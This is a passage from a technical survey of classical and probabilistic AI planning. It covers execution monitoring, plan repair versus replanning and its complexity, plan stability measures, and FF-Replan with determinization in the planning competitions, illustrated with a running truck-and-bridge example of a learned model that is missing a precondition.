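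In one of their examples, a robot has to fetch two objects from different rooms. It must move to each room, prepare the object there and grasp it. If another agent hands it the second object after its first move, the monitor detects that the robot is already holding it. The program then works backwards through the dependencies and removes three actions that are no longer needed, so the robot only has to prepare and grasp the first object.

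Borrajo and Veloso compared this method with one that replans whenever the observed state differs from the expected one. In the room experiments, the simulated robot discovered five new objects after every action. These objects were irrelevant to the task, but each discovery made the comparison method replan. The experiments mainly show how much time an agent can save by ignoring irrelevant changes.

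Unlike a kernel, their list omits facts that were true at the start and that no action supplies, such as the second object being in its room. A triangle table has these facts in its first column. If somebody removes the object, a robot that senses only the listed facts may not find out until it tries to pick the object up.

*GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for office tasks such as making charts and slides from a data file. A large language model translates the user's request into a planning problem, and a classical planner solves it. Each action in the plan has one piece of code that carries it out and another that checks whether it succeeded. If the check fails, the system replans.

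These checks can be very simple. After the system reads a data file, it tests only whether the result is a data table, so a table with the wrong contents would pass. Because the checks run after each action and don't examine what the rest of the plan needs, a problem with a later step may remain hidden until the system reaches that step.

### Checks taken from a wrong model

People wrote the action model for GenPlanX, and Borrajo and colleagues leave learning one to future work. If an agent has learned its model, the monitor can have the same gaps as the planner. A kernel contains only preconditions that appear in the model. Fritz and McIlraith prove that their monitor continues a plan only if the plan is valid, but they define validity relative to the model. *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System* (Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty, 2008) presents a shared description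 for planning and monitoring as an advantage because it gives both the same precise meaning, but an omission in that description can also affect both.

On the bridge, none of the four ways of monitoring gives a warning. The truck is at A with the package on board, and the learned model lacks the condition Loaded = no.

- The next action requires TruckAt = A, which is true.
- The kernel also requires the package to be on the truck, which is true.
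- The observed state is exactly the state that the model predicted after loading.
- The plan across the bridge is still the shortest one in the model.

The agent already observes that Loaded = yes, but nothing in its model connects this fact with the bridge, so better sensors would not help. Boutilier's calculation can't help either, because it assigns failure probabilities only to preconditions in the model. The first sign of the error comes after the truck has tried to cross, which is too late if the bridge has collapsed. At the barrier, the agent observes TruckAt = A, but its model predicted TruckAt = C.

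Monitoring works better against wrong effects, because the agent can often discover them before another action depends on them. With the false airport effect that ARMS learned, the kernel after loading the truck includes the fact that the city centre is an airport. An agent that checks this fact will stop before the aeroplane takes off. Checking can also reveal that the model lacks an effect that makes a needed fact false. But the agent must observe the fact, because if it updates its records from the model's prediction, it will copy the error into them.

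A superfluous precondition causes false alarms instead. The model learned from the first crossing alone requires the package to be at A, so its monitor will stop the empty truck if somebody moves the package to B just before the truck sets off, although the crossing would have succeeded. But a safe model also contains every real precondition, so its monitor will stop the truck if somebody unexpectedly loads it before the bridge, whereas a monitor that uses the optimistic model will not.

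An engineer can add checks that do not come from the learned model. GenPlanX has such checks for each action, written by its programmers. A check of the bridge's weight limit would prevent the failed crossing even if the planner's model did not contain that limit. But somebody has to know about the limit first, and the check has to run before the crossing.

### Why one surprise does not reveal its cause

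Suppose the truck has tried to cross, but its position sensor still shows it at A. A rule against loaded trucks would explain this, but so would wheels that happened to slip or workers closing the bridge a minute earlier. Fritz and McIlraith also name faulty sensors as a cause, so the truck may even have reached C. Another of their papers, *Monitoring Policy Execution* (2007), also considers planners that leave out unlikely outcomes to save time. An unexpected state may then be one that the model allowed but the planner ignored.

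A single observation that all of these explanations predict cannot separate them, but it can change how probable each one is. Suppose that one crossing in ten fails by chance, and that the agent initially assigns a 1% probability to a hidden rule that makes every loaded crossing fail. After one failure, the probability of the rule rises to about 9%, so chance is still much more likely. It rises to about 50% after a second failure and 91% after a third, if chance failures are independent. But if workers have closed the bridge for the day, repeated attempts will also fail. To distinguish a closure from a load limit, the agent would have to try something different, such as crossing with an empty truck.

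An agent that reacts to every failure in the same way is in effect assuming that every failure has the same kind of cause. PLANEX repeats an action whenever the kernel before it is still true, which is sensible if the action failed by chance. At the barrier, the truck is still at A with the package on board, so PLANEX would keep sending it onto the bridge. Replanning with the same model does not help, because the shortest plan still starts with crossing the bridge.

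## After a failure, is it better to plan again from scratch or to repair the old plan?

Replanning uses none of the old plan, while plan repair tries to reuse parts of it. In most experiments, repair has been faster and has changed less of the plan. But neither method helps if an error in the model caused the failure and the model isn't corrected.

### Removing steps and adding steps

In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning*, van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe plan repair as two operations, removing actions that stand in the way of the goal and adding actions that lead to it. In their example, a driver about to leave for a meeting finds a flat tyre. She can add the actions for changing the tyre and keep the rest of the plan. If that would make her late, it is better to remove the drive from the plan and take a taxi.

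Adding actions is ordinary planning, so an existing planner can do it. Choosing what to remove is harder, because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ possible subsets. The procedure that van der Krogt and de Weerdt propose considers only some of them and works from the edges of the plan inwards:

1. It finds the actions that depend on the current state, and those that produce a goal or an effect that no other action uses.
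2. It removes each of these actions in turn, which gives a set of shortened plans.
3. For each shortened plan, it uses the planner's own heuristic to estimate how much work is needed to complete it.
4. The planner tries to complete the most promising one by adding actions, and then the others if that fails.
5. If none of them works, the procedure removes larger groups, which also include the neighbouring actions, and merges groups that overlap.

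If every attempt fails, the procedure eventually removes the whole plan and the planner starts from scratch.

Suppose the loaded truck is at A with two actions left, crossing the bridge and unloading, when it detects that workers have closed the bridge. In this case the model does contain the precondition that the bridge is open. Removing the unloading would leave an impossible crossing in the plan. If the procedure removes the crossing instead, the planner only has to replace the journey to C, which it does with the two drives through B, and the unloading stays in the plan.

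Van der Krogt and de Weerdt added their repair procedure to an existing planner, VHPOP, and tested it on more than 250 problems. Each problem was a task with a known plan and a few changes to its initial state or goals. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases. Compared with GPG, an earlier repair system, it took about a third as long on average in a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, but about twice as long in a domain with rockets. An old plan can also misdirect the search. In one delivery problem, the planner backtracked 45 times when it started from scratch and 228 times when it repaired the old plan.

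The repaired plans were slightly longer. Suppose a robot's plan takes a ball from A to B, and the goal changes so that the ball must go to C. The robot can keep the plan and add three actions at the end (pick up the ball at B, move to C, drop it), moving the ball in six actions total. If it first removed the three actions that take the ball to B, it would need only four new ones. The procedure selects the six-action version because it tries to minimize new planning, and it estimates that adding three actions is easier than adding four.

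### Why repair can be faster in practice but not in theory

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that reusing an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch. They consider a new task, an old plan for another task and a number k, and ask whether the new task has a plan that keeps at least k steps of the old one. When k is zero, this is the same as asking whether the new task has any plan, so answering the question for every k can't be easier than planning.

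In general, repairing a plan is not harder than planning from scratch either, because both problems are *PSPACE-complete*. They are among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems in polynomial time.

Nebel and Koehler show that reusing a plan is hard in the worst case, even if only one goal has changed. A simple argument makes this plausible. An agent could build up any set of goals by starting with none, for which the empty plan works, and adding one goal at a time. If it were always easy to adjust the plan for one more goal, planning for the whole set would be easy too, as long as the plans stayed short.

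Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler found a restricted class of planning problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, but for which deciding whether a new plan can keep at least k steps of the old one is *NP-complete*, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. The extra difficulty comes from having to find out which combination of old steps can stay.

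These theorems are consistent with the experiments. A worst-case result describes the hardest problems of each size, whereas the disturbances in the experiments often affect only a small part of the plan. A practical repair procedure also need not keep as many steps as possible. The procedure of van der Krogt and de Weerdt drops old steps whenever its estimate favours doing so. *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* describes giving up the demand for minimal change as a way to avoid the extra complexity. Nebel and Koehler accept that reuse may save time in some situations, and recommend keeping as many steps as possible only where dropping a planned step has drawbacks.

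### Plan stability

An agent may want to keep the old plan even if repair saves no time. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argue that similarity between the new plan and the old one is valuable in itself. They call this *plan stability* and measure it by a distance between the two plans:

*distance = number of actions only in the old plan + number of actions only in the new plan*

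Repeated actions count separately, so if the old plan loads a package twice and the new one loads it once, the distance increases by one. A smaller distance means a more stable plan. When the truck finds the bridge closed, its remaining plan is to cross and unload, and its new plan is to drive to B, drive to C and unload. The new plan drops one action and adds two, so the distance is 3.

Fox and colleagues compared planning from scratch with a repair method based on LPG, a planner that makes local changes to a flawed plan until it works. LPG can therefore start from an old plan. In their experiments, repair produced more stable plans than replanning and could also produce them faster. The disturbances they tested changed only the initial state or the goals, as if something had happened after the agent finished planning but before it started to act.

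In 2020, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended the comparison to disturbances during execution. They changed the LPG method to start from the state after the disturbance and repair only the remaining actions. They also tested SHOPFixer, their own repair method for *hierarchical* planning, in which a planner divides a task into smaller tasks until only single actions are left. SHOPFixer records which action supplies each fact that a later task depends on. If a disturbance makes one of these facts false, SHOPFixer finds the first task that depends on it and replans from the task one level above.

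Their tests covered more than 700 problems in three domains, each with a random disturbance that broke the rest of the plan. SHOPFixer was substantially faster than replanning. The LPG method had a clear advantage in Openstacks, a manufacturing domain, but not in Rovers or Satellite. In Rovers, repair and replanning both took about 0.02 seconds on most problems, so repair could save little time. With both planners, repaired plans were closer to the original than new plans were.

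Goldman and colleagues did not use the 2006 distance for this result. They object that it ignores the order of the actions and treats every replacement as equally large. For example, replacing truck 1 with truck 2 on a journey counts as much as replacing it with a boat. They prefer a measure based on data compression, which counts two plans as similar if a compression program can use one to shorten its description of the other.

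### Finding the closest plan that works

None of these methods guarantees that the repaired plan is the closest one possible. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, obtain this guarantee by translating the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs. Reusing an action from the old plan has cost 0, up to the number of times it occurs there, and adding any other action has cost 1. At the end, the translation adds a cost of 1 for each old action the new plan has not used. The total cost equals the distance defined by Fox and colleagues, so any planner that guarantees a minimum-cost plan will find the closest one.

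Saetti and Scala created 666 repair problems by executing one, two or five random actions before the start of an old plan. They gave each problem to several planners, with and without the translation, and allowed 30 minutes per attempt. Without the translation, the planners did not use the old plan.

| Planner | Guarantees the cheapest plan | Problems | Solved from scratch | Solved by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
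| A* without guidance | yes | 318 | 118 | 189 |
| A* with a heuristic | yes | 318 | 125 | 234 |
| Delfi1 | yes | 318 | 243 | 229 |
| Lama | no | 348 | 247 | 263 |
| BFWS | no | 348 | 173 | 175 |

The translation helped A* most, because A* explores free actions first and so follows the old plan as far as it can. The translation made Delfi1, the winner of a 2018 planning competition, slightly worse. Saetti and Scala attribute this to the time Delfi1 spends preparing the translated problems before searching. Repair's advantage also shrank as the disturbance grew. After one random action, A* without guidance solved 74 problems by repair and 39 from scratch; after five, it solved 49 and 37.

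The guaranteed plans were much closer to the old ones. In Data-Network, the average distance from the old plans was 1.8 for Delfi1 with the translation and 8.9 without it. A version of the LPG repair method and Delfi1 with the translation both solved all 48 problems in this domain, but the average distance was 4.9 for LPG and 1.9 for Delfi1. The guarantee holds only if the planner finds the cheapest plan. In Termes, a domain with very long plans, Lama's average distance was 1,160 with the translation and 605 when it planned from scratch.

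The closest plan may also have a high total action cost, because the translation replaces the original action costs with penalties for deviating from the old plan. If adding one very slow action would repair the old plan, this method will prefer that to a fast plan that differs from the old one in two actions.

### What counts as a repair

Repair methods for hierarchical plans do not all solve the same problem. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests SHOPFixer, IPyHOPPER and a method called Rewrite. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER may abandon a half-finished task and start it again in another way. Rewrite plans the whole task again from the beginning, but the new plan must start with exactly the actions the agent has already executed. The whole plan, including those actions, must follow the rules for dividing tasks into subtasks.

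This difference matters when a disturbance undoes the calibration of a satellite's instrument. Rewrite finds no repair, because recalibrating would put two calibrations in a row. The test domain allows no such plan, since every calibration belongs to a sequence that continues with an observation. The other two methods treat the instrument's preparation as failed and repeat it.

Zaidins and colleagues ran each problem 50 times with random disturbances and a 300-second limit. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER solved every Satellite problem, while Rewrite solved between 60% and 85%. In Rovers, SHOPFixer did better than IPyHOPPER on some large problems. On the last one, SHOPFixer's success rate was 100% and IPyHOPPER's was 36%. SHOPFixer and Rewrite solved every Openstacks problem, but IPyHOPPER sometimes ran out of time.

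Rewrite was the slowest method overall because it plans again from the beginning. This is only weak evidence against the approach, since Rewrite had not yet been optimised for speed. In Satellite, it never ran out of time, so each of its failures there proved that no repair existed under its strict definition of repair. An agent that needs a plan quickly will usually prefer the looser definition, but the strict one makes sense if the rules for dividing tasks express requirements on the whole course of events.

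### When to keep the old plan and when to drop it

Van der Krogt and de Weerdt mention that repairing a plan can preserve bookings and promises to others that would be costly to undo. They also expect people to accept a repaired plan more readily than one that looks entirely different. Saetti and Scala add that people may have spent considerable effort checking the old plan and can reuse some of this work if the new plan is similar.

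A new plan that differs little from the old one can still disrupt other agents. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) describes two agents that share vehicles. The first plans to take a package to another city by van. The second plans to pick up the van there and drive it to a village that trucks cannot reach. Before the first agent sets off, its driver becomes unavailable and the van turns up in a nearby village. A replacement driver can either take a truck already in the city or walk to the village and fetch the van.

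Because the driver has changed, neither new plan contains any of the five old actions. The truck plan has five actions and the van plan nine, so their distances from the old plan are 10 and 14. The truck plan scores better on stability and also delivers the package 88 time units earlier. But the second agent then finds no van in the city and loses 368 time units. Babli and colleagues propose comparing the objects used in the old and new plans, such as vehicles and packages, and the van plan scores better on that measure. The best measure depends on what other people or agents rely on. If the second agent had been waiting for the package rather than the van, the truck would have been the better choice.

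Planning from scratch is better when nobody depends on the old plan and little of it suits the new situation. It can also find opportunities that repair would miss. If a road opens from A to C and the model includes it, a new plan can use that road, whereas a method that looks for the plan closest to the old one will keep the route through B.

### When the model is wrong

At the barrier, a planner that always returns the shortest plan will keep returning the bridge plan as long as the model stays unchanged. A planner that makes random choices might return the long road, but the failed attempt does not make this more likely.

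Repair can also keep returning the plan that failed. The remaining plan, to cross and unload, still works according to the model. The general procedure of van der Krogt and de Weerdt checks whether the current plan already solves the task and, if so, returns it unchanged. Its history of the plans it has considered only prevents it from considering the same ones repeatedly during its search, and does not record what happened when the agent acted.

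SHOPFixer would look for a task with a false precondition, find none and leave the plan unchanged. Saetti and Scala's method guarantees maximum stability, so it would be certain to return the bridge plan, whose distance from the old plan is zero. The plan would then fail again.

Some repair systems can escape because a person has prepared them for particular failures. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe one, O-Plan, that checks the effects of each action and inserts a ready-made repair plan if a needed effect is missing. An engineer could write a repair plan that sends a truck round by B if it has tried to cross and has not reached C.

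Without this kind of help, the smallest change that breaks the loop is to remember one failed combination of state and action:

*do not cross from A to C when TruckAt = A, PackageAt = on the truck and Loaded = yes*

The planner checks this memory during its search and skips the crossing only in that state. The shortest remaining plan is then to drive to B, drive to C and unload. A repair method that checks the memory will find the same plan, because the old one no longer counts as valid. No smaller change would be enough, because the planner can still choose the bridge plan unless this transition is excluded.

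If the domain is deterministic and failed attempts change nothing, the agent cannot keep failing forever, because each failure adds a new combination of state and action to the memory, and there are only finitely many. The memory never rules out a plan that would work, because it contains only actions that are impossible in the states recorded with them.

It can still take many failures, because each remembered failure applies only to the exact state in which it happened. Suppose the state also includes whether the truck's radio is on. After the first failure, the planner may switch the radio on and try the bridge again, since this plan takes three actions, including the unloading, and the long road takes at least as many. With ten irrelevant yes/no variables, the same loaded crossing could fail in 1,024 states.

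The agent could instead forbid all crossings until it has delivered the package. This would break the loop after one failure, regardless of the radio's state, but it would also rule out crossings with an empty truck, which might be needed for another part of the task. Adding the precondition Loaded = no would exclude only the crossings that fail. But a single failure may not show that the load caused it, so the agent needs a model-repair method to decide what to add.

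Any permanent ban is a mistake if the crossing failed by chance. An agent that cannot tell whether it did could allow a few attempts before adding the combination to its memory. If one crossing in ten fails at random and the failures are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail only once in a thousand times. A limit of three attempts would then rarely make the agent give up a usable bridge, and at the barrier it would add only two failed attempts compared with an immediate ban.

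## Why do planners that ignore uncertainty and replan often succeed, and when do they fail?

When actions can fail by chance, an agent may meet unexpected states even if its model is correct. It could decide in advance what to do after every possible outcome, but the number of states to consider can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The planner FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004 by planning as if every action's outcome were certain and making a new plan whenever something else happened. This approach works well when a bad outcome only causes a delay. It can fail when a bad outcome cannot be undone and the agent could have chosen a safer action.

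### Planning as if nothing were random

In probabilistic planning, the model lists the possible outcomes of each action with their probabilities. FF-Replan begins with *determinization*, which means that it replaces each action with one or more actions that have a single outcome each. The result is an ordinary classical problem, which a fast classical planner called FF can solve. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the procedure:

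1. FF-Replan determinizes the model once, before execution starts.
2. FF looks for a plan from the current state to the goal.
3. FF-Replan predicts the states that the plan will pass through and stores the planned action for each of them.
4. The agent executes the stored actions. If it reaches a state with no stored action, FF makes a new plan from there with the same determinized model.
5. This continues until the agent reaches the goal.

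Yoon and colleagues tried two ways of determinizing an action. *Single-outcome determinization* keeps only the most likely outcome. *All-outcomes determinization* turns each outcome into a separate action, so FF can plan with whichever outcome it needs. During execution, FF-Replan translates the chosen action back into the original one.

Suppose loading a package succeeds eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the package on the ground. Single-outcome determinization models loading as always succeeding. If loading fails, the agent is still in a state whose stored action is "load", so it tries again, and it needs 1.25 attempts on average. But if loading succeeds only three times in ten, single-outcome determinization keeps only the failure, and FF finds no plan. All-outcomes determinization also keeps the success as a separate action, so FF can still plan to load the package, and the agent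 needs about 3.3 attempts on average.

All-outcomes determinization discards the probabilities, so in the determinized model an action that reaches the goal once in a thousand attempts looks as good as one that always does.

Yoon and colleagues point out that the all-outcomes version selects an action only if it begins some plan with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. If the domain has finitely many states and no dead ends, and FF always finds a plan, the agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, because every state offers some chance that the whole remaining plan works, and the agent can keep trying. But this may take a long time. For example, a one-action shortcut might have a 1% chance of working and otherwise change nothing, while a reliable route takes two actions. If FF returns the shorter plan, the agent will need 100 actions on average instead of two.

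### The competitions of 2004 and 2006

The planners competed over the internet. A server sent each planner an initial state and a goal. The planner replied with an action, the server returned the new state, and so on. In 2004, each planner had 15 minutes per problem for 30 trials, including communication time.

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won, and Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table shows how many trials reached the goal. The last column gives the best result of any other single planner.

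| 2004 domain | Trials | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9 problems) | 270 | 210 | 270 | 270 |
| Boxworld (5 problems) | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Tyres, with roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sorting files | 30 | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Air travel | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 30 | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Tyres, without roadside help | 30 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
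| Exploding blocks | 30 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Blocksworld and Boxworld suit replanning because their mishaps are harmless. If a block falls onto the table or a vehicle arrives in the wrong city, the agent can continue from there. Besides the replanning planner, only one planner had a perfect score in both domains, and it relied on human-supplied knowledge.

The single-outcome version failed on two of the larger Blocksworld problems, apparently because FF took too long to solve them. This surprised Yoon and colleagues, since the all-outcomes version gives FF more actions to consider. Their best explanation is that FF could find plans faster in the all-outcomes version by using failures as shortcuts. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, but a failed attempt to pick up a block does it in one.

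In the air-travel domain, the agent has to repeat a "complete" action until the flight takes effect, and each attempt has a very small chance of success. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so the single-outcome model contains no plan that reaches the goal. The all-outcomes version reached the goal every time.

The two tyre domains differ mainly in what happens after a flat tyre. In one, the driver can call for a spare, so replanning always works. In the other, a driver who has no spare is stuck, and only one of the two routes has spares along the way. Single-outcome determinization leaves the flat tyre out of the model. All-outcomes determinization includes it, but FF can always choose the outcome in which the tyre holds, so its plans don't favour the route with spares. Both versions reached the goal in only 7 of 30 trials, while another planner succeeded in all 30.

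In the exploding-blocks domain, putting a block down may set it off and destroy whatever is underneath. The best strategy is to keep putting the block down on something the goal does not require until the block explodes, and only then build the tower. FF-Replan ignores the probability of an explosion, so nothing in its planning favors this precaution. But the planners that did reason about probabilities never reached the goal, so a planner needs more than the right probabilities to solve such a problem.

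FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues tested both versions on its 135 problems, 15 in each of nine domains. Each planner again had 30 trials per problem. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| 2006 domain | Dead ends? | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 77 | 86 | 100 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 100 |
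| Random | no | 73 | 100 | 65 |
| Zeno (air travel) | no | 7 | 100 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | yes | 0 | 71 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 0 | 54 | 23 |
| Schedule | yes | 0 | 51 | 54 |
| Tireworld | yes | 69 | 82 | 91 |

Averaged over the nine domains, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 77% of trials, the single-outcome version in 41%, and FPG, the official winner, in 54%. The all-outcomes version even led in three of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues think this is mainly because FF can handle larger problems than planners that calculate with probabilities.

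Yoon and colleagues also found that the 2006 problems were easier in the areas where FF-Replan is weak. In Exploding Blocksworld, it mattered much less whether a planner considered explosions, and a destroyed table no longer meant immediate failure. In Tireworld, many problems did not require a careful choice of route, and in those that did, FF-Replan seems to have avoided flat tyres by luck. They therefore attribute much of their own planner's success to the choice of problems. They suggest that organizers test problems with a replanner during design to make sure it does badly on some.

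Success rates also don't show how many actions the agent needed. In Blocksworld, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan took 73 actions on average in its successful trials, while FOALP, which succeeded in every trial, took 37. In Pitchcatch, it took 588 actions and FPG took 20, although FPG succeeded less than half as often and may have solved only the easier problems. In the Random domain, however, FF-Replan needed 20 actions and FPG needed 103.

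### When ignoring the probabilities loses

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, studied which problems a replanner handles worse than a planner that takes probabilities into account. They call such problems *probabilistically interesting*. An informal summary from 2018, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, lists three conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
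- At some point where the paths separate, the agent's choice of action changes the probability of following each one.
- On the way to the goal, the agent has a choice between two actions that differ in their risk of leading to a dead end, and it still has some chance of reaching the goal after either one.

The last condition excludes cases in which discarding the probabilities does no harm. The all-outcomes version would not choose an action that could never lead to the goal, and ignoring risk would not affect a choice between two actions that carried the same risk. Ordinary Blocksworld does not meet the last condition because a dropped block is not a dead end. The tyre domain without roadside help meets all of the conditions.

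Little and Thiébaux illustrate the problem with a climber who is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back, and the climb down is then safe. Calling costs one extra action and removes all the risk, but two of three determinizations lead to the wrong choice:

| Determinization | Cost of climbing down alone | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Choice | Chance of survival |
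|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | 1 action | 2 actions | climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costing 1 | 1 action | 2 actions | climb alone | 60% |
| All outcomes, each costing −ln(probability) | −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 | −ln 1 − ln 1 = 0 | call for help | 100% |

The first determinization leaves out the fall. The second includes it as a separate action, but the planner ignores that action because it does not lead to the goal. Replanning cannot help after the fall.

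In the third determinization, adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so a plan's total cost is the negative logarithm of the probability that every action has its intended outcome. The plan with the lowest total cost is therefore the one most likely to go exactly as intended.

The problem file by Thiébaux and Little (2008) on the 2008 competition website gives the risk as 50-50 in its story but sets it at 0.4 in its code. The difference matters for the first determinization, which keeps only the more likely outcome, because at exactly 50% neither outcome is more likely. Above 50%, the planner keeps the fall instead of the safe landing. Climbing alone then no longer leads to the goal, so the planner calls for help. Its behaviour switches abruptly at 50%, although a 49% risk of death is hardly more acceptable than a 51% risk.

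Costs based on probability do not solve every such problem. Suppose passers-by hear each call with probability one half, and the climber can call as often as necessary. Calling and then using the ladder now costs −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, more than the 0.51 for climbing alone, so the planner chooses to climb, even though a climber who keeps calling will eventually get the ladder. The calculation treats an unheard call as being as bad as a fatal fall, because both depart from the intended sequence. If there were time for only one call, climbing alone would be the better choice, with a 60% chance of survival against 50%, but with time for two calls, the chance of rescue rises to 75%.

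Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, attribute the drawbacks of determinization mostly to considering each outcome in isolation, and add that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. This can happen even without dead ends, as with the shortcut that works once in 100 attempts. Little and Thiébaux's conditions therefore identify where a replanner risks missing the goal, but not where it wastes time.

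### Putting some of the uncertainty back

Researchers have kept the fast classical planner and changed the problems they give it. In one approach, *hindsight optimization*, the program draws outcomes at random in advance instead of letting the planner choose convenient ones. For each sampled future, it fixes the outcome every action would have at every time step, and the classical planner looks for a plan that works in that future. The program repeats this for many futures before the agent takes its next action.

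How the program combines the results matters. In 2007, Yoon and colleagues sketched a version that selects the most frequent first action among the plans. If the planner returns the shortest plan, this version fails on the climber problem. Climbing alone works in about 60 of 100 sampled futures and is the shortest plan in each of those, so the program selects it by about 60 votes to 40.

*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) describes a planner that instead evaluates the states the agent can reach with its next action. A successful plan exists in all 100 futures after the call for help, while climbing alone leads to the goal in only about 60, so the planner calls for help. It did better than FF-Replan and several probabilistic planners on many competition problems and other probabilistically interesting ones.

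Hindsight optimization can still be too optimistic, because it plans for each sampled future as if the agent knew that future in advance. Suppose nobody is near the house. The climber can climb down alone, with a 60% chance of survival, or step onto a ledge with two drainpipes. Each pipe independently has a 50% chance of holding, and if the climber picks one that breaks, the fall is fatal. At least one pipe holds in 75% of the sampled futures, and in those futures the planner always picks one that holds. It therefore gives the ledge a score of 75% and prefers it to climbing down, although a climber who has to guess survives only half the time.

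Yoon, Fern and Givan also tried a simpler method called *policy rollout*. The program simulates each possible next action, then uses FF-Replan to choose the later actions without information about future outcomes. It repeats this several times and compares the average results. In the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld, a prototype did significantly better than FF-Replan alone. Both methods are slow because the program must solve many planning problems before each action.

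RFF, the winner of the 2008 competition, does more of its planning before execution. As Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter describe in *RFF*, it starts with a path based on the most likely outcomes. It then uses the full model to find the states the agent could reach if something else happened, and uses FF to find a path from each of them. After every round, it simulates many executions to estimate the probability that the agent reaches a state for which it has no planned action. It stops when this estimate falls below a chosen limit.

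For example, suppose a journey has ten drives, each with an independent 10% chance of a wrong turn, and a wrong turn changes the route but not its length. A plan that covers only the expected route will need replanning in 65% of journeys. This falls to 26% if the plan also covers every journey with one wrong turn, and to 7% if it covers every journey with up to two. The planner solves more problems in advance, but the agent is less likely to have to stop and replan. RFF can also save work by looking for a path back to states that its plan already covers, rather than all the way to the goal.

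This limit applies to the probability of having to replan. It does not limit the probability of missing the goal in the same way, and Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues acknowledge that RFF did not handle dead ends. On the climber problem, RFF's first path would be to climb down alone. The climber has a 40% chance of falling, and FF can find no path from the resulting state. RFF adds paths from uncovered states, but adding them would not make it call for help instead.

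Pineda and Zilberstein let the planner ignore a chosen amount of uncertainty. They divide each action's outcomes into *primary* and *exceptional* ones. In each execution it considers, the planner uses the full model until it has counted k exceptions. From then on, it assumes that only primary outcomes can occur and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

Single-outcome determinization is the special case with one primary outcome per action and k = 0. In the journey with ten drives, allowing for one or two wrong turns means setting k to 1 or 2. If more than k exceptions occur, the agent replans. Adding the exception counter enlarges the full state space, but with a good choice of k and primary outcomes, the planner may have to examine far fewer states.

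The formulation assumes that the agent can always still reach the goal, so the climber example needs a small change. Suppose a fall costs 100 but the climber still ends up on the ground. With k = 0 and a safe landing as the primary outcome, climbing alone appears to cost 1, while calling for help costs 2. With k = 1, climbing alone costs 1 + 0.4 × 100 = 41, so the planner calls for help. It would also call for help with k = 0 if both the landing and the fall were primary outcomes.

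Pineda and Zilberstein report that using more primary outcomes and allowing some exceptions can both improve on standard determinization. They also found that the most likely outcome is not always the best one to keep. Choosing well requires comparing the expected costs of the resulting plans, including the cost of replanning.

### What changes when the model is learned

In the competitions, the organizers gave the planners the actions and their possible outcomes, so applying the results to learned models is an inference. FF-Replan starts with the true list of outcomes and discards information from it, whereas a learned model may be missing a bad outcome. Pineda and Zilberstein similarly distinguish models that deliberately leave something out from models that are incomplete because information is missing.

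The single-outcome version of FF-Replan is the closest comparison to an agent whose learned model lacks some outcomes, because it plans with only the most likely outcome of each action. It still reached the goal in all 150 Boxworld trials. An agent with a learned model could probably recover from a missing outcome by replanning too, if the outcome did no lasting harm and the rest of the model was correct. For example, if a package fell beside the truck, the agent could plan to load it again even if its model didn't include that possibility.

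Missing outcomes are much more serious if they include a dead end. Someone who plans for the climber with the true model can correct a bad determinization by adding the fall from the model's list of outcomes. A learner can do this only if the fall appears in its data. If the risk of falling is 40%, there is a 22% chance that three randomly chosen attempts to climb down alone were all successful. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one bad outcome, the learner needs 6 attempts at that risk, 59 if the risk is 5%, and 299 if it is 1%. If it learns only from executions that reached their goal, its data will never contain a fatal fall.

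If the learned model omits the fall, none of the improvements to FF-Replan would reveal the omission. Climbing alone would have a success probability of 1 and a logarithmic cost of 0. It would work in every future that hindsight optimization samples, RFF would estimate no risk of replanning, and a reduced model would have no exception to count. These calculations may all be correct for the learned model and still lead to a plan with a 40% chance of death.

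A learned model can also contain an outcome that never occurs, and a planner that uses all-outcomes determinization may then choose an action that cannot succeed. If the model wrongly includes an outcome in which a loaded truck crosses the bridge, FF-Replan will keep sending the truck to the barrier, like any planner that doesn't update its model after a failure.

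## How does an agent correct its model from failures, and how many failures does that take?

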